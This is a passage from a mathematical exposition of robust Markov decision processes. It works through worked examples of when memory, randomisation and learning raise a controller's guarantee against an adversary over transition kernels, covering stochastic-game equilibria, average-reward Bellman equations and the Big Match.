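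If the set comes close to the midpoint without including it, the gain is small. Suppose the good action leads to G with probability $(1+\delta)/2$ and the bad action with probability $(1-\delta)/2$, so that $\delta = 1$ in the original example. A single random trial now identifies the better action with probability $(1+\delta)/2$. Using that action earns $\delta$ per visit on average, and using the worse one earns $-\delta$, so the expected reward on every later visit is

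$$\frac{1+\delta}{2}\,\delta - \frac{1-\delta}{2}\,\delta = \delta^2.$$

The total is $3.84\,\delta^2$. With $\delta = 0.2$ it comes to 0.15, whereas a controller that knew the kernel would earn 0.95. With more trials, the controller would identify the better action more reliably, but it would have to wait longer to use what it had learned.

The last row of the table gives the result when the modeller drops the tie between the two actions. The set becomes SA-rectangular, and the adversary can send both actions to B. The controller can no longer infer from seeing $a_1$ lead to B that $a_2$ leads to G, as it could in the original example. Every policy then loses 1 on every visit, for a total of $-\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. The robust Bellman equation for this larger set gives the same value.

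Some real problems have a set with two opposite kernels and nothing between them. For example, an operator may have two unlabelled buttons, one that starts a pump and one that stops it. No possible wiring makes each button work half the time, so the midpoint of the two kernels does not describe any real pump. Wang and colleagues call non-convex sets a natural choice when the modeller believes that the real system is deterministic. They also note that some methods for fitting ambiguity sets to data produce a union of several convex sets, which need not be convex.

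### A policy that needs only a clock

A Markov controller gained nothing in the keep-or-switch example, so Wang and colleagues use a different process to show that such a controller can also beat the Bellman value. The process starts in state I, which gives no reward, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.8$. The other two states are W and L (B and C in the paper), and the process never leaves either one once it arrives. State W gives a reward of 0.6 at every step, so arriving there is worth $0.6/(1-0.8) = 3$. State L gives no reward. The adversary chooses between two kernels.

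| | Action $a_1$ in state I | Action $a_2$ in state I |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel 1 | stay in I | I or W, probability 1/2 each |
| Kernel 2 | W or L, probability 1/2 each | I or L, probability 1/2 each |

The solution of the robust Bellman equation is $u(I) = 1$. To check this, let $x$ again be the probability of $a_1$ and substitute $u(I) = 1$, $u(W) = 3$ and $u(L) = 0$ into the right-hand side. The expected value of the next state is $x + 2(1-x) = 2 - x$ under kernel 1 and $\tfrac32 x + \tfrac12(1-x) = \tfrac12 + x$ under kernel 2. The controller does best by making these equal, at $x = 3/4$, where both are 1.25, and $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$. The best stationary policy therefore plays $a_1$ with probability $3/4$ and earns 1 under either kernel.

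The better policy plays $a_1$ at step 0 and $a_2$ at step 1. If the process is still in I at step 2, the controller uses the three-quarters mixture from then on. Under kernel 2, the first action sends the process to W or L with equal probability, so the policy earns $0.8 \times \tfrac12 \times 3 = 1.2$. Under kernel 1, the first action leaves the process in I. At step 1, $a_2$ leads to W, worth 3, or back to I, where the mixture is worth 1, so the value at that point is $0.8 \times (3+1)/2 = 1.6$. Discounting by one more step gives the value at the start,

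$$0.8 \times 1.6 = 1.28.$$

The paper gives this last figure as 1.44, both where it states the result and in the proof. Since 1.44 is $0.9 \times 1.6$, the discount factor in the final step was probably mistyped as 0.9. The conclusion holds with either figure, because the policy's worst case is 1.2, under kernel 2, which is above 1.

This policy depends only on the time and the current state, but these are enough to identify the kernel. Under kernel 2, playing $a_1$ at step 0 always moves the process out of I. If the process is still in I at step 1, the adversary must have chosen kernel 1. A stationary policy cannot use this information, because it must choose actions in I the same way at step 1 as at step 0.

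Once the controller knows that it faces kernel 1, it can drop the cautious mixture and play $a_2$ at every later step. This is worth 2 under kernel 1, since $v = 0.8\,(v+3)/2$ gives $v = 2$, and it raises the total at the start from 1.28 to 1.6. The guarantee remains 1.2 because kernel 2 is the worse case. Under kernel 2, the process can reach W only through $a_1$, with probability at most one half and no earlier than step 1. No policy can earn more than 1.2 under this kernel, even with full memory, so 1.2 is the max-min value for both Markov and history-dependent controllers.

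As before, the gain disappears when the adversary can change kernels or average them. A Markov adversary can use kernel 1 at step 0 to keep the process in I, then kernel 2 at step 1, when the controller plays $a_2$. The process then falls into L half the time, and the policy's total drops to $0.8^2 \times \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.32$, well below what the stationary mixture guarantees. If the set includes the average of the two kernels, a stationary adversary can choose that average. Both actions then leave the process in I with probability 1/2 and lead to W and L with probability 1/4 each, so the controller's actions make no difference and every policy earns 1, the solution of $v = 0.8\,(v/2 + 3/4)$.

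### A coin that the adversary cannot see

The third example shows that a controller that may not randomise can gain from memory even if the ambiguity set is convex. The process starts in state $I_0$, moves to $I_1$ or $I_2$ with equal probability, and reaches state I at step 2 in either case. From there it continues as in the keep-or-switch example, with a reward of 1 in G and −1 in B. The adversary may choose any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Action $a_1$ leads to B with probability $\alpha$ and to G otherwise, while $a_2$ leads to G with probability $\alpha$ and to B otherwise.

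In the robust Bellman equation, a controller that cannot randomise must choose one action in state I, and the adversary then makes that action lead to B. So $u(I) = \gamma(-1 + \gamma u(I))$, which gives $u(I) = -\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, or −4.74 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The process starts two steps earlier, at $I_0$, so the value there is $\gamma^2$ times this, $-\gamma^3/(1-\gamma^2)$, or −3.84.

A controller with memory can use the fork at the start as a coin. If the process passed through $I_1$, the controller plays $a_1$ on every visit to I, and if it passed through $I_2$, the controller always plays $a_2$. The policy is deterministic, because the history determines every action. Now let a Markov adversary choose a different $\alpha_t$ at every step. Its choice in state I can depend on the time but not on which way the process went at the fork. Half of all runs therefore have an expected reward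 of $1 - 2\alpha_t$ on the next step and the other half have $2\alpha_t - 1$, so the average is

$$\tfrac12(1-2\alpha_t) + \tfrac12(2\alpha_t-1) = 0.$$

The controller's total is 0 whatever the adversary schedules. No policy can guarantee more, since the adversary can set $\alpha_t = 1/2$ throughout.

The coin does not have to be perfectly fair. If the process went to $I_1$ with probability 0.6, the adversary could hold the average reward to −0.2 per visit by always making $a_1$ bad. The total would be −0.77, still far above −3.84.

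The controller uses the result of one coin toss forever, which is safe only if the adversary never learns it. A history-dependent adversary sees which way the process went, so it makes $a_1$ bad after $I_1$ and $a_2$ bad after $I_2$. The controller then loses 1 on every visit, and its total falls back to the Bellman value of −3.84.

Against a stationary adversary, the controller can manage without the fork by following a timetable. Wang and colleagues let it alternate, with $a_1$ at step 2, $a_2$ at step 4 and so on. Since the adversary has to keep the same $\alpha$, the expected rewards alternate in sign and the total is

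$$(1-2\alpha)\left(\gamma^3 - \gamma^5 + \gamma^7 - \dots\right) = (1-2\alpha)\,\frac{\gamma^3}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

The worst case is $\alpha = 1$, which gives −0.40 at $\gamma = 0.9$. This small loss remains because $a_1$ always comes first and so has slightly more weight after discounting. The controller can remove it with a different timetable, in which it keeps a running total of the discount factors on the visits assigned to each action and gives the next visit to the action with the smaller total. If $\gamma^2$ is at least one half, the two totals approach the same limit, and the controller's expected reward is 0 for every $\alpha$.

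A timetable does not protect the controller against a Markov adversary, which knows the timetable and can schedule $\alpha_t$ so that each planned action is bad when the controller takes it. The controller instead needs to base its actions on a random past event that the adversary's schedule cannot follow.

### Learning and hiding

Wang and colleagues write that the dynamic programming principle fails precisely when the controller can learn about the worst-case adversary by experimenting. That fits the first two examples well, but not the policy based on the fork. The process is equally likely to pass through $I_1$ or $I_2$ under every kernel, so the controller learns nothing about $\alpha$ from the fork. It gains because the adversary cannot predict its next action.

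The two kinds of gain disappear under different conditions. If the controller may randomise, it no longer needs the fork. Randomising raises the Bellman value at $I_0$ from −3.84 to 0, and memory adds nothing further as long as the set of kernels is convex. The keep-or-switch example shows that the gain from learning remains even when the controller may randomise. That gain disappears if the adversary can change the kernel during play, or if the set includes a kernel that makes the actions indistinguishable.

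A controller can also benefit from both at once. Suppose that it still may not randomise, but that the adversary is stationary and has to choose between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. If the controller always tries $a_1$ first, the adversary makes $a_1$ bad, and the controller loses 1 at step 3 and then gains 1 at every odd step from step 5 onwards. Its total at $\gamma = 0.9$ is

$$-\gamma^3 + \frac{\gamma^5}{1-\gamma^2} = 2.38.$$

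If the controller instead uses the fork to choose which action to try first, the reward at step 3 averages 0 and the total rises to 3.11. Learning raises the guarantee from −3.84 to 2.38, and hiding the first move adds another 0.73.

The fork also raises a question for modellers who rule out randomised policies on ethical grounds, as in medicine. Suppose a clinic chose between two treatments based on which of two receptionists had admitted the patient. The rule would be deterministic, but to the patient it would be a lottery. A modeller who objects to lotteries as such would have to exclude such rules too, by letting treatment depend only on the medically relevant parts of the patient's history.

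## Does the problem have an equilibrium, as a stochastic game does?

The controller in these examples benefits from an opponent that cannot respond. In a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, both players can respond. With discounted rewards, such a game always has an equilibrium, or saddle point, which is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Satia and Lave noted in 1973 that robust decision problems closely resemble these games. But robust problems change some of the rules, and they do not always have an equilibrium.

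### Shapley's game

Two players watch a process move among finitely many states. In each state $s$ they simultaneously choose actions, $i$ for the first player and $j$ for the second. The second player pays the first $g(i,j,s)$, and the process moves to $s'$ with probability $q(s' \mid i,j,s)$. Both players then see the new state and the two actions, and may base later choices on everything they have seen.

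Suppose the players already knew the value $v(s')$ of continuing from each state. In state $s$ they would then face a one-off game with the payoff table

$$g(i,j,s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} q(s' \mid i,j,s)\, v(s').$$

If both players may randomise, every finite table of this kind has a value, which is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee and the lowest to which the second can limit it. Setting $v(s)$ equal to the value of the table for each state $s$ gives a recursion much like the robust Bellman equation, and discounting again ensures a single solution. Each player then has an optimal stationary strategy, which uses one fixed mixture of actions per state and is optimal even against an opponent who remembers the entire game.

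The three-state process fits this form. In state I the controller picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ while the adversary picks which of them leads to G. The controller wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin on every visit, and the value is 0.

### What a robust problem changes

A robust problem restricts the adversary's moves to the ambiguity set. In Shapley's game, the adversary can choose between two actions with equal probability, which has the same effect as averaging their transition probabilities. In a robust problem, that average may lie outside the set. Wang and colleagues note that the controller can usually still randomise freely.

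The adversary may also have less memory than the controller, down to a single kernel for all time.

Shapley's players also see each other's past choices, whereas the controller in a robust problem sees states and actions but never the probabilities the adversary chose. In the noisy version of the keep-or-switch example, the good action leads to G with probability 0.6 and the bad one with probability 0.4. If the controller could see the adversary's choice after the first visit, it would average 0.2 on every later visit, for a guarantee of $0.2 \times 3.84 = 0.77$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. A controller that sees only where its actions led can guarantee about 0.25, as a calculation below shows.

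### When the differences are harmless

Grand-Clément translates robust problems into stochastic games in two ways, depending on the ambiguity set. With an SA-rectangular set, the players take turns. In state $s$ the controller picks an action $a$, which moves the game to an intermediate position $(s,a)$. The adversary then picks a distribution from $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, and the next state is drawn from it. Two turns must discount as much as one original step, so each turn has the discount factor $\sqrt{\gamma}$, about 0.949 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Rewards arrive one turn late, and dividing them by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ corrects for this.

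With an S-rectangular set, the players move simultaneously. The controller draws an action while the adversary picks a block of probabilities from $\mathcal{P}_s$ that covers every action the controller might take.

Unlike the robust problem, both games let the adversary remember and randomise, and let each player see the distributions chosen earlier. For discounted rewards, this extra freedom makes no difference if the set is SA-rectangular and compact, or S-rectangular, convex and compact. Both players then have optimal stationary strategies. In the simultaneous game, the adversary's strategy may mix several blocks, but their average has the same effect on play and, by convexity, also belongs to the set. The adversary's equilibrium strategy is therefore a single kernel $p^*$.

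The controller's policy $\pi^*$ guarantees the value against every opponent in the larger game, including one that must fix its kernel in advance. Against the kernel $p^*$, no controller can do better than that value, even one that can see past probabilities. So the pair remains an equilibrium when either side loses memory or information. Wang and colleagues reach this conclusion without the translation. They show that if the maximum and minimum in the robust Bellman equation can be swapped without altering its solution, the max-min and min-max values agree in all nine pairings of memory.

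The usual minimax theorems do not apply directly to the total reward, because it is not linear in a stationary policy or in the kernel. But the one-step payoff in the Bellman equation is linear in each, so Grand-Clément applies a minimax theorem there, one state at a time, and then combines the results into an equilibrium for the whole problem.

A modeller who finds the equilibrium kernel and optimises against it alone may end up with a policy that has no useful guarantee. If the set in the three-state example includes every average of the two kernels, the equilibrium pairs coin tossing with the half-and-half kernel and has value 0. Every policy earns 0 against that kernel, including the policy that always plays $a_1$, but that policy earns −4.74 if $a_1$ is the bad action.

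A worst-case kernel for the optimal policy need not be an equilibrium kernel. The coin-tossing controller earns 0 under every kernel in the set, so they are all worst cases for it. But a controller that knew the kernel could earn more than 0 under any of them except the half-and-half kernel, so only that one is an equilibrium kernel.

### A guarantee without an equilibrium

Now suppose the set contains only the two original kernels. The learning policy tries one action at random, then keeps it or switches. It earns the max-min value of 3.84 under either kernel, so both are worst cases for it.

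If the adversary settles on the kernel in which $a_1$ is good, the controller gains by switching from the learning policy to always playing $a_1$, which earns 4.74. The adversary then gains by moving to the other kernel, where always playing $a_1$ earns −4.74. The learning policy is optimal for a controller that must commit first, but it cannot be part of a saddle point because it is not a best reply to either of its worst-case kernels.

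| Controller | Max-min value | Min-max value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| History-dependent | 3.84 | 4.74 | 0.90 |

Memory shrinks the gap to $\gamma$, the unavoidable cost of not knowing the kernel on the first visit.

Grand-Clément shows that, for stationary controllers and a compact S-rectangular set of kernels, the max-min value equals the min-max value over the convex hull, which is the set together with all averages of its members. The max-min and min-max values over the original set are therefore equal exactly when that set contains a kernel as hard on the controller as the hardest one in the hull. Adding the half-and-half kernel to the two original ones is enough to make them equal, although the resulting set of three kernels is not convex.

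A history-dependent controller can have an equilibrium even when this test fails. In the process with the states W and L, the policy that plays $a_1$ at step 0 and $a_2$ from then on earns the least, 1.2, under kernel 2, and no policy earns more under that kernel. This policy and kernel 2 therefore form a saddle point, but the robust Bellman equation gives a value of only 1, so the dynamic programming principle fails even though the problem has an equilibrium.

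The choice of reply still matters, because always playing $a_1$ also earns 1.2 against kernel 2, but under kernel 1 it leaves the process in I forever and earns nothing.

### One draw, kept for good

Shapley's players close the gap by randomising, and a stationary adversary can do something similar if it may draw one of the two kernels at random before play begins but must then keep it. This does not lower the max-min value, because an average of a policy's totals under the two kernels is never below the smaller total. But it can lower the min-max value, because a controller that knows the adversary's strategy now knows the odds but not which kernel was drawn.

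Let $\rho$ be the probability that $a_1$ is the good action. On the first visit the controller does best to play the likelier action, for an expected reward of $|2\rho - 1|$. Whichever action it tries, the outcome reveals the kernel, so it can collect 1 on every later visit, and no policy can collect more. Its best total is therefore

$$\gamma\,|2\rho - 1| + \frac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 4.74 if the kernel is certain, 4.38 if $\rho = 0.8$, and 3.84 if $\rho = 1/2$. The adversary does best by choosing $\rho = 1/2$, which limits every controller to at most $\gamma^3/(1-\gamma^2)$. The learning policy guarantees exactly that amount, so the problem again has an equilibrium, with value 3.84.

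The same device works for any finite set of kernels, provided the controller has full memory and may randomise. Such a controller can pick a complete policy at random before play and follow it throughout. By Kuhn's theorem, a history-dependent policy that randomises at each step can produce the same results. So if we list a policy's totals under each kernel, the controller can obtain any weighted average of the lists that individual policies produce. The attainable lists form a convex, closed and bounded set, and the controller's payoff is the average of a list's entries, weighted by the adversary's odds of drawing each kernel. A minimax theorem therefore applies, and the max-min value equals the min-max value once the adversary may draw its kernel at random.

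The adversary's probabilities act as a prior, which in statistics describes beliefs about an unknown quantity before any data arrive. The max-min value is therefore what the controller could earn if it knew the worst possible prior and updated it as data arrived.

This gives the best guarantee for the noisy example. Under even odds, each outcome is equally informative whichever action the controller tried, so the controller gains nothing by choosing an action just to learn from it. Its best reply is to play the action that the outcomes so far favour and to toss a coin when they are balanced. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this earns about 0.25. By symmetry it earns the same under either kernel, so this is also the most the controller can guarantee. Deciding after a single trial guarantees only 0.15.

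Grand-Clément describes finding the best policy when the kernel is drawn once from a known prior and then stays fixed as a multi-model Markov decision process. This problem is intractable in general, even with two kernels. The equilibrium may therefore exist even if no one can compute it for a large problem.

### A fresh draw at every step

Suppose instead that the adversary tosses its coin again at every step. On any single visit, $a_1$ still leads to G with probability 1/2, but the outcome of one visit now gives no information about the outcome of the next. If the controller plays $a_1$ on its first two visits, it reaches G both times with probability 1/4, compared with 1/2 when the adversary keeps its first toss.

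Grand-Clément proves that when the draws are independent and the controller does not observe them, only the average kernel at each step affects the expected reward. Here the average is the half-and-half kernel, so drawing a new kernel at each step has the same effect as making the set of kernels convex. The controller then gets at most 0, whereas it can get 3.84 if the kernel is drawn once and kept.

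The same distinction matters in what Grand-Clément calls distributionally robust Markov decision processes, where the adversary chooses a probability distribution $\nu$ over kernels from a set of distributions that the modeller considers plausible. (Wang and colleagues use "distributionally robust" more broadly, for robust reinforcement learning with any ambiguity set of transition probabilities.) The version that Xu and Mannor studied draws a new kernel at every step. If the plausible distributions are independent across states and their average kernels form a convex, compact set, the problem is equivalent to an ordinary robust problem over those averages. Some stationary policy is then optimal, and the controller cannot raise its guarantee by learning.

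If the model draws the kernel once, the objective becomes

$$\sup_{\pi}\; \inf_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \nu}\left[R(\pi,P)\right],$$

where $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under kernel $P$. Here the adversary picks a prior, and learning can raise the guarantee. A modeller can also rule out implausible priors. If experts agree that $a_1$ is good with probability at least 0.6, the controller can try $a_1$ first and expect a reward of at least 0.2 on that visit. Its guarantee rises from 3.84 to $3.84 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 4.02$. The modeller's choice between the two versions depends on the source of the randomness. A factory that receives one machine of unknown type has a single draw to live with, while weather that varies independently from day to day calls for repeated draws.

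### Does the adversary see the current action?

The order of moves within a step also affects the value. In the one-step example with rewards of 50 and 100, the value was 55 when the adversary saw the controller's action and 75 when it did not. Each version has its own equilibrium. Suilen and colleagues point out that work on S-rectangular sets assumes, often implicitly, that the adversary cannot observe the latest action.

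Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, develop both versions for systems whose states may vary continuously. The state follows $X_{t+1} = f(X_t, A_t, W_t)$, where $f$ is a known function, $A_t$ is the action and $W_t$ is random noise. The adversary chooses the distribution $\psi$ of the noise from a set $\mathcal{P}$. If it is aware of the current action, the Bellman equation is

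$$u(x) = \sup_a \left[\, r(x,a) + \gamma \inf_{\psi \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\psi}\, u(f(x,a,W)) \right].$$

If it is unaware, it must choose one distribution against the controller's whole mixture $\phi$:

$$u(x) = \sup_{\phi}\; \inf_{\psi \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi,\psi}\left[\, r(x,A) + \gamma\, u(f(x,A,W)) \right].$$

If rewards are bounded and $r$ and $f$ are uniformly continuous, each equation has exactly one bounded continuous solution, which is the value of the corresponding problem. As with SA- and S-rectangular sets, the controller has a reason to randomise only against the unaware adversary.

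The paper recommends aware adversaries for systems that react to the controller's actions, as in portfolio management. It suggests an unaware adversary for a workshop that makes goods to order, where the manager chooses how fast to work on each job and the noise is the time between customers' arrivals. Customers do not usually time their orders to the speed of the machines, so protecting against arrivals that respond to the chosen speed would make the manager too cautious.

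Being observed does not always hurt the controller, though. Suppose one of two assets gains 10 per cent and the other loses 10 per cent, and the adversary decides which. An investor who puts everything into one asset, chosen by a coin toss, breaks even on average against an unaware adversary but loses 10 per cent against an aware one. An investor who splits the money equally breaks even against both. When an action can be a blend of alternatives, as it often can in continuous problems, the blend may give the same protection as a coin toss, even if the adversary sees it.

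### When one side cannot see the state

So far the controller has known the current state. In a partially observed problem, a player sees only a signal of the state and has to act on beliefs about it. The adversary can be in this position too. Grand-Clément shows that if the adversary must choose a kernel before learning the current state, its best reply to a stationary policy depends on the probabilities that its previous kernel gave to each state.

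When some states are hidden from the controller, the adversary's memory can matter where it otherwise would not. Suppose a machine drops a ball into a left or a right cup, and the controller then guesses which, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. After each guess the controller sees the answer, and the machine drops the next ball. The controller guesses on the odd steps, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The adversary may set the machine to drop the ball always on the left or always on the right. Only the drop is uncertain, and the controller cannot influence it, so the uncertainty set is SA-rectangular.

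| What the players see | Adversary must keep its first choice | Adversary may choose again each time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller sees the ball before guessing | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Neither player sees the other's choice | 3.84 | 0 |
| Adversary sees the guess before placing the ball | 2.94 | −4.74 |

When the controller can see the ball, it never guesses wrong, and it makes no difference whether the adversary can change its choice. This agrees with the general result for SA-rectangular sets. When the ball is hidden, the guessing game has the same values as the keep-or-switch example, 3.84 against a fixed machine and 0 against one that can change.

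The last row reverses the order of choice, so the adversary places the ball after hearing the guess. If it can choose again, it can make every guess wrong. If it has to keep its first choice, it can make only the first guess wrong, and the controller gets 2.94.

Bovy, Suilen, Junges and Jansen formalise robust problems with partial observation as games whose value depends on both nature's memory and the order of choice. Suilen and colleagues call the two orders "agent first" and "nature first". When states are hidden, a modeller has to specify both nature's memory and the order of choice, even if the ambiguity set is SA-rectangular. Otherwise, two programs that start from the same set of probabilities can be solving different games.

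## What changes when only the long-run average reward counts?

A queue or a stockroom may run for years, and a manager who cares about its steady performance has no obvious reason to count today's reward above next month's. The usual measure in such cases is the gain, the long-run average reward per step:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\; \frac1n\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

A single early loss does not affect the gain, which helps a controller that has to learn. But an early mistake that permanently lowers the reward per step lowers the gain by the same amount.

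The average reward does not always converge. In the keep-or-switch process, where G pays 1, B pays −1 and one of two actions always leads to G, suppose the controller ignores what it sees and alternates between $a_1$ and $a_2$ in blocks of visits, starting with $a_1$ and making each block much longer than the last. If $a_1$ is good, the average comes close to 0.5 at the end of each late $a_1$ block and close to −0.5 at the end of each late $a_2$ block. If $a_2$ is good, the pattern is reversed. Under both kernels, the upper limit of the average is 0.5, as high as if the controller had known the kernel, and the lower limit is −0.5. A guarantee about the upper limit can therefore be nearly worthless, so the examples below use the lower limit wherever the two differ.

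### An equation that may have no solution

Without discounting, total rewards can grow forever, so the Bellman equation has to work with differences between states. Let $\alpha$ be the gain and let $u(s)$ measure the head start that comes from beginning in state $s$. The constant-gain robust Bellman equation is

$$u(s) + \alpha = \sup_{\phi}\; \inf_{p_s \in \mathcal{P}_s}\; \sum_a \phi(a)\left[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_{s,a}(s')\,u(s') \right].$$

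"Constant gain" means that $\alpha$ must be the same for every state. Adding a constant to every $u(s)$ in a solution gives another solution, so only the differences in $u$ between states matter.

In the discounted equation, the factor $\gamma$ shrank the gap between any two guesses at the solution, which guaranteed that a solution exists. The average-reward equation has no such factor, so it may not have a solution. For example, suppose a process stays forever in whichever of two states it starts in, and the reward per step is 0 in one state and 1 in the other. The equation reduces to $\alpha = 0$ in the first state and $\alpha = 1$ in the second, so no single $\alpha$ satisfies it in both.

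Wang and Si (2025) show in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* that the equation has a solution if and only if the difference between the highest and lowest discounted values stays below some fixed bound for all $\gamma$ below 1. In the two-state process, this difference is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

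If a solution exists for an S-rectangular set, its gain $\alpha^*$ is unique and equals the max-min value in three of the four pairings the paper considers.

| | Adversary history-dependent | Adversary stationary |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller history-dependent** | $\alpha^*$ | can exceed $\alpha^*$ |
| **Controller stationary** | $\alpha^*$ | $\alpha^*$ |

Suppose that in every state the controller uses a mixture $\phi$ that attains the maximum. Then, whatever the adversary does, the expected reward at each step is at least $\alpha^*$ plus the expected fall in $u$. Over $n$ steps, these falls add up to the expected difference between the first and last values of $u$. This difference is bounded, so its contribution to the average reward tends to zero as $n$ grows. The stationary policy therefore guarantees a long-run average reward of at least $\alpha^*$, even against an adversary with full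 memory.

To hold the controller to $\alpha^*$, the adversary has to answer each mixture with the worst probabilities for that mixture. A stationary controller uses one mixture per state, so a fixed kernel is enough. If the controller's mixture changes with its history, the adversary's answer has to change too, which a stationary adversary cannot do.

### Can each side still reach every state?

Wang and Si's conditions for a solution depend on whether either player can cut off part of the state space. They call the controller communicating if, whatever stationary policy it uses, the adversary can bring the process from any state to any other by its choice of kernel. The name is a little confusing because the property describes what the controller cannot prevent. The adversary is communicating if, under every kernel in the ambiguity set, the controller has some policy that leads from any state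 to any other. The "weakly communicating" versions allow extra states, provided that the process eventually leaves them for good whatever the other side does.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the adversary can always bring the process from the best state to the worst in 20 steps on average. The best state is then worth at most 20 more than the worst at any discount factor, because the adversary can drive the process to the worst state and play from there as if the process had started there, and the controller collects at most 1 per step on the way. The discounted values therefore stay within a fixed distance of each other, as the test requires. If the controller is weakly communicating and both sides choose from compact sets, the same bound holds for every policy, and the constant-gain equation has a solution.

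If the adversary is the weakly communicating side, the same kind of argument solves a different equation, with the maximum and minimum swapped:

$$u'(s) + \alpha' = \inf_{p_s \in \mathcal{P}_s}\; \sup_{\phi}\; \sum_a \phi(a)\left[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_{s,a}(s')\,u'(s') \right].$$

Its gain $\alpha'$ is never below $\alpha^*$, because the controller now chooses second. The two gains are equal if both sides choose from convex, compact sets. They are also equal for an SA-rectangular set if the controller can pick any single action.

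These conditions cover systems that earlier theory did not. Wang and Si describe two queues, each with room for two customers, and one server that deals with one customer per step. At most one new customer joins each queue per step. If the server always works on queue 1, that queue eventually stays empty and the other stays full. Always working on queue 2 has the opposite result. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023), an earlier study of SA-rectangular sets, relied on a state that the process keeps revisiting under every policy and every kernel, and no such state exists here. But a server that moves between the queues can bring the system from any state to any other, except that the two queues can never both be full after the first step. If all the kernels in the set allow the same transitions and differ only in the transition probabilities, the adversary is weakly communicating.

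### Why the cost of learning disappears

Wang and Si prove that the max-min value is $\alpha'$ when a history-dependent controller faces a weakly communicating stationary adversary, as long as the controller may choose any single action. The controller can therefore guarantee as much as if it had known the kernel from the start. If the controller is also weakly communicating and the sets are compact, the best stationary policy guarantees only $\alpha^*$. Memory then raises the guaranteed average reward by exactly $\alpha' - \alpha^*$, and a stationary policy is optimal only if the two equations have the same gain.

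Their example is the keep-or-switch process with two kernels. Both sides are communicating: whichever action the controller prefers, the adversary can make it lead to G or to B, and under either kernel the controller can reach both states by choosing its action. The two equations have these solutions:

| Order of choice | Gain | $u(I)$ | $u(G)$ | $u(B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller first | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
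| Adversary first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The best stationary policy still tosses a coin on every visit and has a gain of 0. A controller that keeps or switches after one trial does better, even if that trial fails. In that case, over the first $2m$ steps, it loses 1 once and gains 1 on $m-1$ occasions, so its average reward is

$$\frac{m-2}{2m} = \frac12 - \frac1m.$$

That is 0.4 after 20 steps and 0.499 after 2,000, and the limit is 0.5. With discounting, the controller had to choose its first action at random to limit the reward it lost by not knowing the kernel, but when only the gain counts, it can choose any first action.

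Slower learning doesn't reduce the gain either. In the noisy version, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a discounted controller could guarantee only about a quarter of what an informed one would earn. An informed controller has a gain of 0.1, and so does a learning controller that always plays the action its evidence favours, because the learning controller picks the wrong action less and less often. The general proof uses a learning algorithm whose regret, the total loss from ignorance, grows more slowly than the number of steps.

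This guarantee doesn't limit how long a policy can perform badly. A policy could do so for its first million steps and still have a gain of 0.5, so a system that runs for only a few thousand steps may never benefit. As in the discounted case, the benefit of memory also disappears if the set includes the half-and-half kernel, because $\alpha'$ then falls to 0.

### The Big Match

Weak communication on the adversary's side means that the controller can recover from a wrong move under every kernel. The Big Match is the standard example of a stochastic game with a move that neither player can undo. Gillette introduced it in 1957, and Blackwell and Ferguson first analysed it in 1968. The controller picks Top or Bottom, and the adversary picks Left or Right.

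| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 at every step from now on | 0 at every step from now on |
| **Bottom** | 0 now, and play continues | 1 now, and play continues |

The controller is in effect guessing the adversary's move, with Top as a guess of Left and Bottom as a guess of Right. It can guess Right any number of times, but its first guess of Left fixes the reward from then on.

The game can be written as a robust decision problem in which the adversary chooses the probability $y \in [0,1]$ of Left. Top leads with probability $y$ to a state that gives reward 1 forever, and otherwise to a state that gives reward 0 forever. Bottom leads with probability $1-y$ to a state with reward 2, and otherwise to a state with reward 0, and both return to the start. The start has reward 0, so a two-step round of Bottom has an expected reward of $1-y$ per step. The ambiguity set is S-rectangular,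 convex and compact, and the controller may randomise. With discounted rewards, these conditions are enough to make memory irrelevant for both the controller and the adversary.

With average rewards they are not. A stationary policy that plays Top with any positive probability will sooner or later play it, so the adversary sets $y = 0$ and the gain is 0. If the policy never plays Top, the adversary sets $y = 1$, and the gain is again 0. Now suppose the controller tosses a fair coin in the first round to choose between Top and Bottom, and plays Bottom in every later round. Against any fixed $y$ its gain is

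$$\tfrac12\, y + \tfrac12\,(1-y) = \tfrac12.$$

No policy can guarantee more than one half, because every policy earns that when $y = 1/2$. The optimal policy needs only a clock, to tell the first round from the others.

This is hard to see in the discounted problem. In the original game, the best stationary policy plays Top with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ at each step, which is 1 in 101 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1 in 1,001 at $\gamma = 0.999$. At each discount factor, this policy secures a weighted average reward of one half. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the probability of Top falls to zero, and the limiting policy, which never plays Top, has a gain of 0.

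The clock policy works only because the adversary has to keep the same $y$. A Markov adversary can set $y = 0$ in the first round and $y = 1$ afterwards, which makes the gain 0 whichever way the coin falls. It can do the same to any timetable. If the controller is certain to play Top eventually, the adversary always plays Right. Otherwise, the adversary picks a round late enough that the chance of the controller first playing Top from then on is as small as it likes. It plays Right before that round and Left from that round on.

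| Controller | Adversary stationary | Adversary Markov or history-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0 | 0 |
| Markov | 1/2 | 0 |
| History-dependent | 1/2 | 1/2, to within any margin |

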